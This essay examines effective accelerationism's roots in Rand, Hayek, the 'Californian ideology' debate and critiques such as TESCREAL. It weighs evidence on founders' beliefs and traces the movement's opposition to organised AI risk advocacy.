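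Effective accelerationism shares with Objectivism only a hostility to the state and an admiration for people who build. Andreessen acknowledges the debt to Rand by naming her character John Galt. The *Notes*, the movement's founding text, cite neither Rand nor her characters, so her influence on them is not established. Today's use of these ideas is much as it was in the earlier period, since businessmen have long enjoyed *Atlas Shrugged* as a reply to people who want to tax or regulate them.

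### Do a few people drive progress?

The case for the heroic founder has three premises:

1. Progress comes mainly from a few exceptional people.
2. They do their best work when they are free of regulators and in control of their companies.
3. Constraints on them therefore leave everybody worse off.

Public funding complicates the claim that founders create their wealth alone. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, as a student employee of a federally funded centre at the University of Illinois. A government grant helped support the Stanford research that became Google. SpaceX was nearly out of money in December 2008 when NASA gave it a contract worth $1.6 billion. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, describe the richest people in technology as private beneficiaries of work that the public had helped fund for decades.

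Defenders of founders can reply that the research was open to everyone and that few people made anything of it. This is a good answer, but it is Schumpeter's argument rather than Rand's. It credits the entrepreneur with the last and riskiest step and leaves room for a state that pays for earlier ones, whereas Rand's ideal society would have had no taxes to pay for the centre in Illinois.

Invention has also become more of a team activity. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million scientific papers and 2.1 million patents and found that teams increasingly produced the most cited work. Schumpeter had expected this, and thought that trained specialists would eventually make the heroic entrepreneur obsolete. A later study by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans partly supports the idea of the heroic founder. It examined more than 65 million papers, patents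 and software projects, and found that small teams tended to open up new directions while large teams developed existing ones. A start-up with three founders fits that pattern, but it is still a team rather than a lone inventor.

Founders do matter to their own firms. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied the deaths of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found that their companies suffered large, lasting damage. Deaths are good evidence because, unlike resignations, they are seldom caused by trouble at the firm. But when a firm shrinks, a rival may take its customers, so the damage to society could be much smaller. Kelly's cases of simultaneous invention suggest that somebody else would often have built the product, perhaps a little later.

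### "Founder Mode"

The most popular statement of the claim that founders need control is *Founder Mode* (Graham, 2024), an essay by Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up school Y Combinator. It describes a talk by Brian Chesky of Airbnb. As the company grew, advisers had told Chesky to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs, and "the results were disastrous". He recovered partly by studying how Steve Jobs ran Apple. Other successful founders in the audience told Graham that the same had happened to them. Graham concluded that there are two ways to run a company, that business schools teach only the managers' way, and that founders do better when they stay involved in details and talk to employees at every level.

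Graham admits that nobody yet knows what founder mode consists of. His evidence comes from a gathering of founders whose companies did well, and founders whose companies failed were presumably not invited. To see why this matters, suppose 1,000 founders start companies and half of them keep close control.

| | Close control | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Become giants | 10 | 5 |
| Survive at a modest size | 40 | 195 |
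| Fail | 450 | 300 |

If Graham invites only the founders of giants, ten of his 15 guests will praise close control, and he will not meet the 450 founders whose companies failed under it. An employee who wants a job that lasts should prefer a company that delegates, but an investor may still be right to prefer close control. If each giant is worth $1 billion and each modest survivor $10 million, the companies under close control are worth $10.4 billion in total, and those that delegate are worth $6.95 billion.

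The best reply to the charge of survivorship bias is that failures hardly matter when successes are enormous and a failure loses only the money invested. This holds for a website that rents out spare rooms, but not when failure injures outsiders. Theranos, a blood-testing company tightly controlled by its founder, gave patients false results.

Data on ordinary start-ups don't support Graham either. Noam Wasserman compared 6,130 American companies and found that they were worth about a fifth less for each kind of control the founders kept, whether over the board or the chief executive's job. Causation may run partly the other way, since investors who pay a high price can demand control in return.

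Practitioners were also divided. In *Reflections on Founder Mode*, Cantrill (2024), the technology chief of the computer maker Oxide, thought Graham was right that founders defer too much to experts and convention. A founder replying in Fortune (2024) advised founders who felt misled by their executives to ask whether they had hired the right ones. Graham himself predicted that founders who can't delegate would use the idea as an excuse, and noted that the conventional method "does at least limit the damage a bad CEO can do".

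### Constraints that help founders

Some companies exist because of constraints on others. California's courts have long refused to enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join or start a competitor. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore could therefore leave Fairchild Semiconductor in 1968 to found Intel, as they had earlier left another firm to found Fairchild. A strict believer in freedom of contract, as Rand was, would have to let Fairchild enforce such a contract if they had signed one. Andreessen's own company, Netscape, also gained from a constraint. The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998, partly over its efforts to crush Netscape, and the courts found that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly.

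Hayek could accept such rules, because they apply to everyone and leave people free to compete. His followers would add that many other rules, such as costly licences, protect established firms from new ones. They are often right, but if some rules are acceptable and others are not, each must be assessed separately, and the general claim that constraints harm everyone no longer holds.

The gains from innovation may also depend on constraints. In *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new machines enrich most people only when workers can organise and bargain for a share. Early factories made their owners rich long before they raised wages much. The political scientist Henry Farrell discusses the book in an essay on Andreessen.

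### What founders say they believe

Paulina Borsook, who had written for *Wired*, reported on the technology industry's politics in *Cyberselfish* (2000). She had attended conferences inspired by Rothschild's *Bionomics* and spent time among cypherpunks. She described a libertarianism that people absorbed from their surroundings, often without choosing it. She was puzzled that an industry that had benefited so much from public funding despised the government. She also thought its new millionaires were stingy. Her book is a good record of how people talked at the height of the dot-com boom, but her reporting can't establish how many of them thought that way.

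A survey in February 2017 produced different results. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies (16 per cent) and excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. They also asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public many of the same questions.

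Only 23.5 per cent of the technology entrepreneurs said they would like a society in which government provided just defence and police, which is almost exactly Rand's ideal. Among the public, 43.8 per cent of Democrats and 62.5 per cent of Republicans agreed. Three-quarters of the entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton, and 82 per cent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. Yet 82 per cent also thought it too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted unions to lose influence. Given four combinations of policies to choose from, 60.1 per cent wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programmes but not to regulate business tightly. No other group in the study had a majority for that combination.

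Broockman and colleagues also tested whether founders were only protecting their own industry. They asked some respondents whether Uber may fairly raise its fares when demand is high, and others whether florists may raise prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93 per cent approved of Uber's practice and 96 per cent approved of the florists', while most of the public thought the florists' practice unfair. Self-interest can't easily explain the entrepreneurs' support for the florists. The entrepreneurs were also much less likely than the public to say that entrepreneurs get too much credit. Belief in the founder was therefore common among people who did not want the kind of society that Ayn Rand's John Galt stood for.

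The sample under-represents companies that had closed, so people with reason to doubt the heroic story are partly missing from it.

Brockmann and colleagues studied richer people, though less directly. Of the 100 richest people in technology on a 2017 *Forbes* list, 30 had verified English-language Twitter accounts. The researchers compared 49,790 of their tweets with the same number from ordinary American users. The rich used words connected with merit in 4,633 tweets and the ordinary users in 2,267. But the list of merit words includes "value", "plus" and anything that begins with "great", which was one of the billionaires' favourite words, so a tweet about a great quarter would count as a sign of meritocratic belief. A second word list, for achievement, gave a similar result, which lends the finding some support, though chief executives tweet partly to advertise. The billionaires promised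 to make the world a better place no more often than other very rich people did.

Both studies are old. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, an American Affairs essay (2025) written from inside the industry, still relied on the 2017 survey to argue that technology people were never really libertarian and value individual ambition for its benefit to society. That argument needs more recent figures. In 2024 The New York Review of Books judged that Trump's supporters were still a minority among the technology elite. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that founders and investors were increasingly siding with Republicans, citing regulation, taxes and hostility to billionaires, while many of their employees remained liberal. By February 2026, Kotkin's *Silicon Valley is Pivoting Away from Trump* (2026) was already describing movement the other way.

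These judgements come from journalists, not from a new survey. Founders' dislike of regulation has probably lasted, since it would explain why some of them changed parties, but it is much less certain that their support for redistribution has. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", a view that would have put him at odds with most founders in 2017. These data don't show whether it still does.

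### Hayek's name on an engineer's creed

Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, is surprised that Andreessen claims Hayek as a saint. Hayek had attacked the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century French thinker, for making a religion of engineering and wanting an elite to rebuild society on rational lines. Farrell counts 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and sees the same religion there, with the market in place of the state. He argues that both creeds use the promise of a magnificent future to dismiss present disagreements and treat anyone who resists a small elite as an enemy of progress.

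Farrell's charge that Andreessen misreads Hayek is about half right. Andreessen reports Hayek's argument about planners accurately. But he also promises that our descendants will live in the stars, and if nobody knows enough to plan an economy, nobody knows enough to promise that. Farrell also concedes that founders can find real support in Hayek, who thought that rich people should help to guide progress because they can afford to try things before anyone knows whether those things are worth having. This reasoning supports having many rich people make different bets independently, but it gives no reason to defer to the ones whose bets succeeded.

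E/acc has the same problem. Verdon and bayeslord credit an impersonal system, yet Verdon's pseudonym honours Jeff Bezos, if mockingly, and the manifesto ends with a list of saints. The *Notes* and "Founder Mode" both start from the complaint that information gets distorted as it moves up a hierarchy. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the people at the top should control less, while Graham thinks the person at the top should bypass the managers and control more. Garry Tan, one of e/acc's sympathisers, read a draft of Graham's essay.

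Defenders of e/acc could reconcile admiration for founders with faith in the market by treating founders as mutations and the market as natural selection. Progress would then depend on having many bold founders rather than any particular one, and failures would provide as much information as successes. On that view, a society should make it easy to start a company and easy to replace whoever runs one. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares, so the other shareholders cannot remove him even if his decisions turn out badly. If the head of a leading AI laboratory had the same protection, only competitors could correct that person's mistakes, and Verdon's worst fear is that one laboratory will leave its competitors behind.

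## The Californian ideology, and whether these beliefs are one

People who trust markets to steer technology often also believe that technology can't be stopped and that governments should leave tech founders alone. Critics have argued since 1995 that these beliefs form a single ideology. If they are right, e/acc is the latest version of a thirty-year-old ideology; otherwise, a reader can accept one of e/acc's ideas without accepting the rest.

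### Hippies, yuppies and the state

The argument began with Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster in London. Barbrook and Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, an essay for the magazine *Mute*, described a mix of "cybernetics, free market economics, and counter-culture libertarianism". They also circulated a longer version of *The Californian Ideology* on the Nettime mailing list, where they began the history with a fight. On 15 May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment. Barbrook and Cameron wanted to know how the heirs of both sides had come to share a creed less than thirty years later. Their answer runs roughly as follows:

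1. The New Left, the young radicals of the 1960s, wanted direct democracy and free expression. The New Right wanted free enterprise.
2. Both took up the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who predicted that electronic media would break the power of big business and big government.
3. The left therefore expected an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak and take part in decisions. The right expected an "electronic marketplace", where everyone could trade.
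4. Since technology would settle the outcome, nobody had to choose between the two.
5. Each side also had a grievance against the state. The left blamed it for paying for weapons, and the right for meddling in markets.

Technological determinism is mainly what lets someone support both the free sharing of information and its owners' right to charge for it. A legislator writing a copyright law has to decide how far to allow each, but someone who expects the network to determine the outcome doesn't have to choose.

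Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology appealed above all to a "virtual class" of programmers, designers and other skilled media workers. They earned good wages and largely set their own hours, but they worked on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of further work. They lived under market discipline and enjoyed some of the hippies' freedom, so an ideology that praised both matched their working lives.

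The essay's best-supported charge is that believers denied how much they had benefited from public money. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the US Defense Department during the Korean War. The federal government funded the internet's development for about twenty years, and government money paid for California's irrigation, highways and universities. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the chip market, American chip-makers joined what Barbrook and Cameron call a state-sponsored cartel. They presumably meant Sematech, which 14 companies set up in 1987 with about $100 million a year from the Pentagon.

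One of their examples could also be used to argue that states waste money on technology. They credit Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, which they call the first computer, to a British government grant, and give the amount as £517,470 in *Mute* and £17,470 on Nettime. The smaller sum is about right, but Babbage never finished the machine, and the government gave up on it in 1842.

Finally, they criticised the ideology as exclusionary. They pointed out that Thomas Jefferson, whose democracy the enthusiasts wanted to recreate online, had owned nearly 200 slaves. They said telephone companies were already bypassing poor neighbourhoods, and they expected a new apartheid between the "information-rich" and the "information-poor". They also called the Extropians a "cult" whose posthuman would give the virtual class's privilege a bodily form.

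Barbrook and Cameron went further and traced the search for artificial intelligence to white Californians' wish for slaves who would not rebel. Gary Kamiya, who accepted the essay's main points in *Salon*, called its link between high-tech libertarianism and racism ludicrous. He was right about AI, because the field's founders began work in Britain and the eastern United States in the 1950s, decades before the 1992 Los Angeles riots that supposedly frightened Californians into wanting robots. The essay's claim about unequal access doesn't depend on this theory and had much better evidence.

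### Rossetto's reply

Louis Rossetto, co-founder of *Wired*, replied in *Mute* in 1996 that the essay showed "profound ignorance of economics". He argued that Europe had already tried the mixed economy that Barbrook and Cameron recommended. He said that large companies such as Siemens and Philips had conspired with bureaucrats to spend taxes on huge technology projects, almost all of which failed, and that the taxes left people with less to spend on technology. He also dismissed the information-poor as a temporary problem, like households without television in 1948.

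Rossetto gave his fullest defence that December to a journalist who disliked his politics. Hudson (1996), in *What Kind of Libertarian?*, told him that *Wired* had become a mouthpiece for people who wanted to let those at the top run wild. Rossetto replied that the top was "running scared". He said that reaching a television audience had once required the approval of one of three networks, but there were now 500,000 websites, and anyone with a computer could start another. He said a left that used to shout "Power to the People" no longer trusted the people. In his view, the enemies of freedom included the Christian right, the "PC-left", and cable and telephone companies that wanted to keep their monopolies. He asked his critics what they would put in place of deregulation and free speech: "The right regulation? Just the correct speech?"

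This is a strong reply to anyone who treats *Wired* as a front for big business. Rossetto was also right to say that a critic should offer an alternative. Barbrook and Cameron offered France's Minitel, an online network that the state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave free terminals to people who agreed to do without a paper directory, and millions were soon using them to book tickets and chat. Minitel shows that a state can build a popular network, but not that it can keep one up to date. The French switched it off in 2012, long after the web had overtaken it.

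But the web came from CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva funded by European governments, and Rossetto used it to publish his claim that European public projects were almost uniformly disastrous. ASML, a Dutch firm that Philips helped to found with public support, is now the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Rossetto was closer to right about access, at least in rich countries, where nearly everyone is now online.

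He was less convincing about his own part in events. He told Hudson that blaming *Wired* for the ideas it reported was like "blaming the weatherperson for the weather", which implies that the magazine had no effect on what it covered. Later in the same interview he contradicted this by saying that covering the revolution was "itself being an agent of change".

### Barbrook's second thoughts, and Turner's correction

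Barbrook told the media scholar Nathan Schneider in an interview that he and Cameron wrote the essay to attract students to a new master's course (Schneider 2023, *Polemic Becomes Canon*). They were too busy to do research in the Bay Area, so they relied on books, magazines and the internet, though Barbrook had spent the summer of 1981 in California. They took the title from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*. Marx and Engels meant that a certain politics could have arisen only in Germany, not that all Germans thought alike, and Barbrook meant the same about California.

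That makes the thesis narrower than many people who use it suppose. It also answers an objection Hudson raised in June 1996, that the technology industry held many ideologies and *Wired* spoke for only one of them. Asked whether the essay had been wrong about anything, Barbrook said, "I don't think so." But he thought it had missed the importance of the Soviet Union's collapse. In his view, the collapse made free markets look like the only option left, so the Californian ideology was really an American one.

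He also recalled Cameron noticing that internet workers in London read the left-leaning *Guardian* and opposed privatising the health service, yet repeated *Wired*'s free-market line when discussing the internet. The American founders surveyed in 2017 held a similar mix of views.

Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, corrected the essay's account of the sixties in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He distinguished the New Left, which marched and organised, from people he called the New Communalists, who had given up on politics. They moved to rural communes and hoped to change society by changing minds, using small-scale tools. Stewart Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 to tell them where to find those tools. Its first issue included books on cybernetics and a Hewlett-Packard calculator.

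Turner then followed the people around Brand. In 1985 Brand helped found the WELL, an early online community. Two years later he started a consultancy with Peter Schwartz, who later co-wrote "The Long Boom". Kevin Kelly edited a successor to the *Catalog* before he joined *Wired*. This is far better evidence of descent than Barbrook and Cameron had, because it shows who carried the ideas and through which institutions.

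Barbrook and Cameron had to explain how radicals who fought Reagan came to agree with him. On Turner's account there is less to explain, because the people who shaped *Wired* had mostly never belonged to that part of the left. Barbrook accepts this. He told Schneider that he had painted with a "broad brush", and that the *Catalog* had been completely silent about the war in Vietnam. Turner also showed that the communes borrowed ideas from Cold War laboratories, where scientists from different fields had worked together informally on military problems. The hippies therefore had more in common with military research than the battle for People's Park suggests.

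Even Turner's history doesn't cover everyone. Rossetto became a libertarian as a student at Columbia University in New York, not through communes or computers. In 1971, more than two decades before *Wired* appeared, he co-wrote an article in *The New York Times Magazine* presenting libertarianism as the creed of a new right.

### E/acc against the essay

E/acc keeps *Wired*'s faith in markets almost unchanged. The essay reports that Kelly regarded the invisible hand and Darwinian evolution as the same thing, which is close to how Verdon and bayeslord describe capitalism in the *Notes*. E/acc is also determinist, though this is less true of Andreessen, who thinks people have to push technology forward.

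The counterculture is harder to find in e/acc. The counterculture Barbrook and Cameron described included campaigns against war, racism and pollution, as well as casual sex and recreational drugs, and e/acc's founding texts promote none of these. E/acc is closer to Turner's New Communalists, who also preferred tools to politics. Its network states resemble communes in that members leave existing society, buy land and make their own rules. Turner found that communes without formal rules often fell under the sway of charismatic leaders and left women to do the housework. Founders of network states have reason to study that history.

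Some of the style survives as well. Thomas Streeter, in *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, asked what made faith in markets seem "even a little bit thrilling" to so many people, and found part of the answer in the careers of Brand and Ted Nelson, the computer visionary who coined "hypertext". A pseudonymous physicist who argues for deregulation with jokes at four in the morning can recruit people an economist would never reach, because the economist's case is seldom thrilling.

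Direct democracy has disappeared from e/acc. In 1996 Rossetto still expected networks to bring "a new kind of democracy". Verdon and bayeslord instead offer a choice of small states competing for members, so a citizen's main power is to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", the power to complain and change things from within. Exit works much better for a programmer with savings than for someone with a sick parent and no passport. The old worry about exclusion therefore applies to e/acc, though it now concerns political power more than internet access.

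Experience with social media may explain why nobody promises an electronic agora any more. Uluorta and Quill (2022) argue in *The Californian Ideology Revisited* that the agora turned into largely unregulated social media platforms. E/acc's founders, who met on Twitter, knew one of these platforms first-hand.

Changing relations with government complicate the essay's charge that technologists deny their ties to the state. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, an article for Tech Policy Press, says that technology companies embraced military contracts, citing competition from China, and that Andreessen went "all in" for Donald Trump. The alliance is not new, since *Wired* put Newt Gingrich on its cover in August 1995. But Andreessen hardly hides the connection. He writes in his manifesto that the military strength of liberal democracies depends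 on technology, and in 2024 his firm raised $600 million for a fund that invests in defence among other industries.

He opposes state regulation but welcomes the state as a customer. That would have appalled Timothy May, but it is consistent with Ayn Rand's minimal state. It is also more typical of investors than of e/acc as a whole. No defence contracts have come to light for Verdon's company, Extropic.

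Andreessen has since adopted the critics' label, though not their claim that the ideology rested on subsidies and exclusion. According to Schneider, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that "the Californian ideology was real and correct". In the same conversation he described an older bargain under which founders got rich, gave their money away and supported liberal causes, and he complained that the other side had broken it. Kevin Kelly writes in *The California Ideology* that he thought the ideology imaginary when he first heard the term in the 1980s, but has become "more sympathetic to its reality". He misdates the term by about a decade, since Barbrook and Cameron coined it in 1995.

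Barbrook gives two answers on whether AI belongs to the Californian ideology. He told Schneider that the ideology was reproducing itself in crypto and AI, where hippie anarchists were again mixing with would-be entrepreneurs. But he also said that self-driving cars were about as far from the ideology as one could get, because they need so much computing power that only a big corporation can develop them. By that standard, training leading AI models doesn't belong to it either, and only tinkering with open models does.

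### Karpf and the old issues of *Wired*

Dave Karpf, who has read through *Wired*'s back catalogue, relies on comparing texts. In a 2023 essay on Andreessen's manifesto, he asked why technology billionaires could not learn anything new, and complained that Andreessen was repeating the *Wired* of the 1990s after three decades in which he could have checked its claims. In *the two bets*, Karpf describes the magazine's villains as "worriers, instead of optimists". He calls today's technology moguls "staunch disciples" of its teachings.

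One of his two bets is Kelly's with Kirkpatrick Sale. The other began in 1980, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more ten years later, after inflation. Ehrlich and his colleagues expected a growing population to use up the supply. The metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. *Wired* profiled Simon as "The Doomslayer" in 1997, 25 years before e/acc began calling its opponents doomers. Andreessen lists Simon among his patron saints.

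In a discussion under another of his posts, Karpf observed that Rossetto, Kelly and Brand had treated optimism both as a strategy for improving the future and as objectively correct. These are different claims. A football team may play better if it expects to win, but its confidence is no guide for someone betting on the match. Andreessen's manifesto also shifts between the two claims, which makes it hard to refute, because citing evidence against the forecast can always look like a lack of courage.

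Karpf has shown a close parallel, and Andreessen's list is some evidence of descent. But the continuity Karpf found is only between one magazine and one investor. Verdon was a small child when *Wired* printed most of these articles, and the *Notes* don't mention the magazine.

### Golumbia's wider net

In the posthumous *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), David Golumbia applied Langdon Winner's term well beyond the libertarian right, to anyone who believed that digital technology is, or should be, beyond the control of democratic governments, whatever they thought of taxes or welfare. He argued that this belief serves the right even when people on the left hold it.

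His evidence is a long survey of the arguments people made in campaigns about open-source software, open access to research, online censorship and net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. He noticed that activists who distrusted corporations often asked for what large technology companies wanted. It is useful to check for this overlap, because a right to publish AI models protects trillion-dollar companies as well as the student in Nairobi a campaigner may have in mind.

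The hostile review had some reason, however, to object to grouping the ACLU with Facebook. In 2020 the ACLU sued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, under a strict Illinois law on the use of people's faces and fingerprints, and in 2022 it won a settlement that restricted the company's sales across the United States. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the same law. An organisation that uses state regulation to restrain a technology company does not believe that technology lies beyond the state. Golumbia could say that the ACLU is cyberlibertarian on some issues and not on others, but the word would then describe positions on particular issues rather than an ideology that somebody holds.

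### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed another grouping in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a belief in spreading minds through space and remaking the universe), rationalism (the movement around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements together explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that they inherit the aims of twentieth-century eugenics.

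Their evidence for the bundle is mostly that the same people were involved in several of the groups. Of the two best-known former Extropians, Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and became a leading longtermist, while Yudkowsky founded the rationalist movement. A few rich donors also supported several of the groups. This is evidence of descent, and it is stronger than any evidence connecting e/acc with the Extropians.

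The link to eugenics is weaker. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But More's version leaves the choice of enhancements to each person, whereas eugenicists wanted to decide who should have children. Some members of these movements have expressed ugly views about race and intelligence, and critics are right to hold them to account, but a shared intellectual history doesn't establish that every member agrees with them.

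The more serious difficulty is that the bundle groups together people who oppose each other. In 2001 Extropians organised against people who wanted to restrain AI, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to restrain it. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no interest in colonising space. James Hughes, the historian of the Extropians, co-wrote a reply in 2023 that compared the theory to a conspiracy theory.

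Torres has answered the point about opponents, and extended the analysis to e/acc, by calling e/acc's quarrel with the doomers a family dispute. Both sides imagine an immense future full of digital minds, and they disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone on the way. How much that disagreement matters depends on the question. Yudkowsky and Verdon would probably both want a foundation to study superintelligence rather than the harm that today's algorithms do to poor people, as one would predict from their shared place in the TESCREAL category. But they give opposite answers on whether a legislature should license large AI models, so the category doesn't help predict where either of them stands on that question.

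### Counting sentences

All these writers chose their own quotations, a problem Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to reduce in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* by setting the rules for choosing texts in advance. The paper treats both the Californian ideology and e/acc as expressions of this "doctrine", an excessive trust in technology's superiority at solving social problems.

Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who control or finance leading AI companies, found 32 eligible texts, and kept two each by the seven who had written most: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025. He coded them sentence by sentence and gave each text a score for and against the doctrine. Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress and four that put efficiency first, which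 is three and two per thousand words. The first kind counts double, so the text scores eight. The ways it responds to worries about AI add or subtract more points. A text with ten points for the doctrine and five against has an "adherence" of five.

The result counts against the idea of a single Silicon Valley creed. The average text leaned towards the doctrine, but scores varied widely, from Andreessen's two essays at one end to Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy at the other. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, then explained them away or proposed to manage them, often with more technology. Among these texts by people who run and fund AI, only *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the one closest to e/acc, acknowledged no risks.

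Pérez-Urbina also reports that enthusiasm rose after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. But only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before the launch and one from after it. Both men's scores rose, which is suggestive, but the sample is small. The scoring also oddly counts a mention of other people's criticism of AI as a point in favor of the doctrine, even if the author takes that criticism seriously.

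A deeper problem is that whether trust in technology is "excessive" depends on what technology can do, which the coding doesn't measure. A writer who correctly predicted in 2020 that AI would soon prove hard theorems would have scored as a believer in its near-magical power.

### What would count against one ideology

Schneider says that the Californian ideology seemed to retreat when technology workers protested against military contracts during Trump's first term, and that it returned in 2025, "if it ever really left". He adds that part of its charm is its ability to wear countercultural disguises. If protest counts as a disguise and collaboration as the real thing, no behaviour could show that the ideology had gone, so the thesis could not be proved wrong, which is a weakness. The term may have lasted partly because it is so loose. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of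 the Californian Ideology*, call it a buzzword that critics have used against Silicon Valley for almost thirty years.

A fairer test of whether these beliefs form one ideology is whether people who hold the first usually hold the rest, and whether people who give one up tend to give up others.

| | Rossetto, 1996 | The *Notes*, 2022 | Andreessen, 2023 | Yudkowsky, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should markets steer the technology? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not advanced AI |
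| Can governments control it? | No | They can slow it but not steer it | They can, and must not | They can, and must |
| Will networks bring a new democracy? | Yes | No such promise | No such promise | No such promise |
| Should minds leave biology behind? | He hoped to see brains linked by computers | Yes | Machines should serve people | Yes, if the new minds have good values |

Trust in markets is the only belief that appears in all of the first three columns, and no belief appears in all four. Yudkowsky changed his mind about what goals a superintelligent machine would have but still believed in an intelligence explosion. Max More dropped his belief in the end of democracy and kept his belief in the end of ageing. Since people can give up one of these beliefs and keep others, the beliefs are a loose collection, even if the same magazines once printed all of them.

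Four columns are only examples, and a survey would be better evidence. Researchers could ask a few thousand technologists about markets, inevitability, posthuman minds and AI licensing, and measure how well each answer predicts the others. The 2017 survey of founders is the closest to this, and it found support for redistribution, which would not be expected from people with a free-market creed.

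Barbrook thinks an ideology serves a class, so his version also implies that members of the virtual class will believe what suits their employers and stop when it no longer does. This fits London's internet workers fairly well, since they supported free markets only in their own industry, but it fits the American founders badly, because they supported free pricing well beyond technology.

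## Opposition to an organised AI risk movement, and other candidates for what is new

Trust in markets connects e/acc with the *Wired* of 1996, but Louis Rossetto never had a Machine Intelligence Research Institute to argue with. Anyone who thinks e/acc is new can start from that difference:

1. By 2022 an organised and funded movement was trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.
2. Earlier techno-optimists faced nothing like it.
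3. E/acc defines itself by opposing it.
4. E/acc is therefore new, even if most of its ideas are old.

### Money before laws

*The New Atlantis* dates the Institute's concern with AI's dangers to 2005. Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the same year, and in 2006 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, from which the forum LessWrong grew. The magazine compares rich founders' support for this work to a financier's support for the arts.

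A few of them gave large sums. By the end of 2022, a foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had granted well over $200 million for work on AI risk. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched a "Future Fund" that hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion within the year. Verdon announced e/acc three months later, when the AI risk movement was richer than it had ever been, though Bankman-Fried lost his fortune that November.

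The movement's political influence came later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety on the "risk of extinction from AI". In October President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government. The Center's political arm then co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first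 day back in office.

The first premise is therefore true of institutes and money. As for laws, e/acc's founders began by opposing ones that nobody had passed.

### How far e/acc defines itself by its enemy

The founders' 2023 conversation with Andreessen seems to date from early March, before either open letter, because they discussed the leak of a Meta model as that day's news. According to the diyhpl.us transcript, bayeslord already expected trouble, saying that people had floated controls on GPUs (the chips that train AI) and licences for training. He called the chip supply the most fragile point "in the whole stack". Verdon imagined Nvidia selling only to organisations that a "priesthood" had approved.

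Verdon also had a personal motive. He said that talented friends had read so much about AI doom that they had lost hope, and that he had heard of suicides. He wanted e/acc to be a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". That is a humane reason to cheer people up, but it has no bearing on whether their fear was justified.

Andreessen compared writers on AI safety to Lenin, who spent years in exile publishing articles that hardly anyone read, until the German government put him on a train to Russia in 1917. Andreessen concluded, "Beware of crazy ideologies and scribblers." The comparison would fit any small group with a comprehensive theory, including e/acc's founders.

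Verdon and bayeslord gave the AI risk movement much less space in their founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The text mentions effective altruism once, criticising its "anti-AGI factions" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), and ends with some replies to "AGI alarmists". Its arguments about thermodynamics, meta-organisms and planning do not depend on the existence of an AI risk movement.

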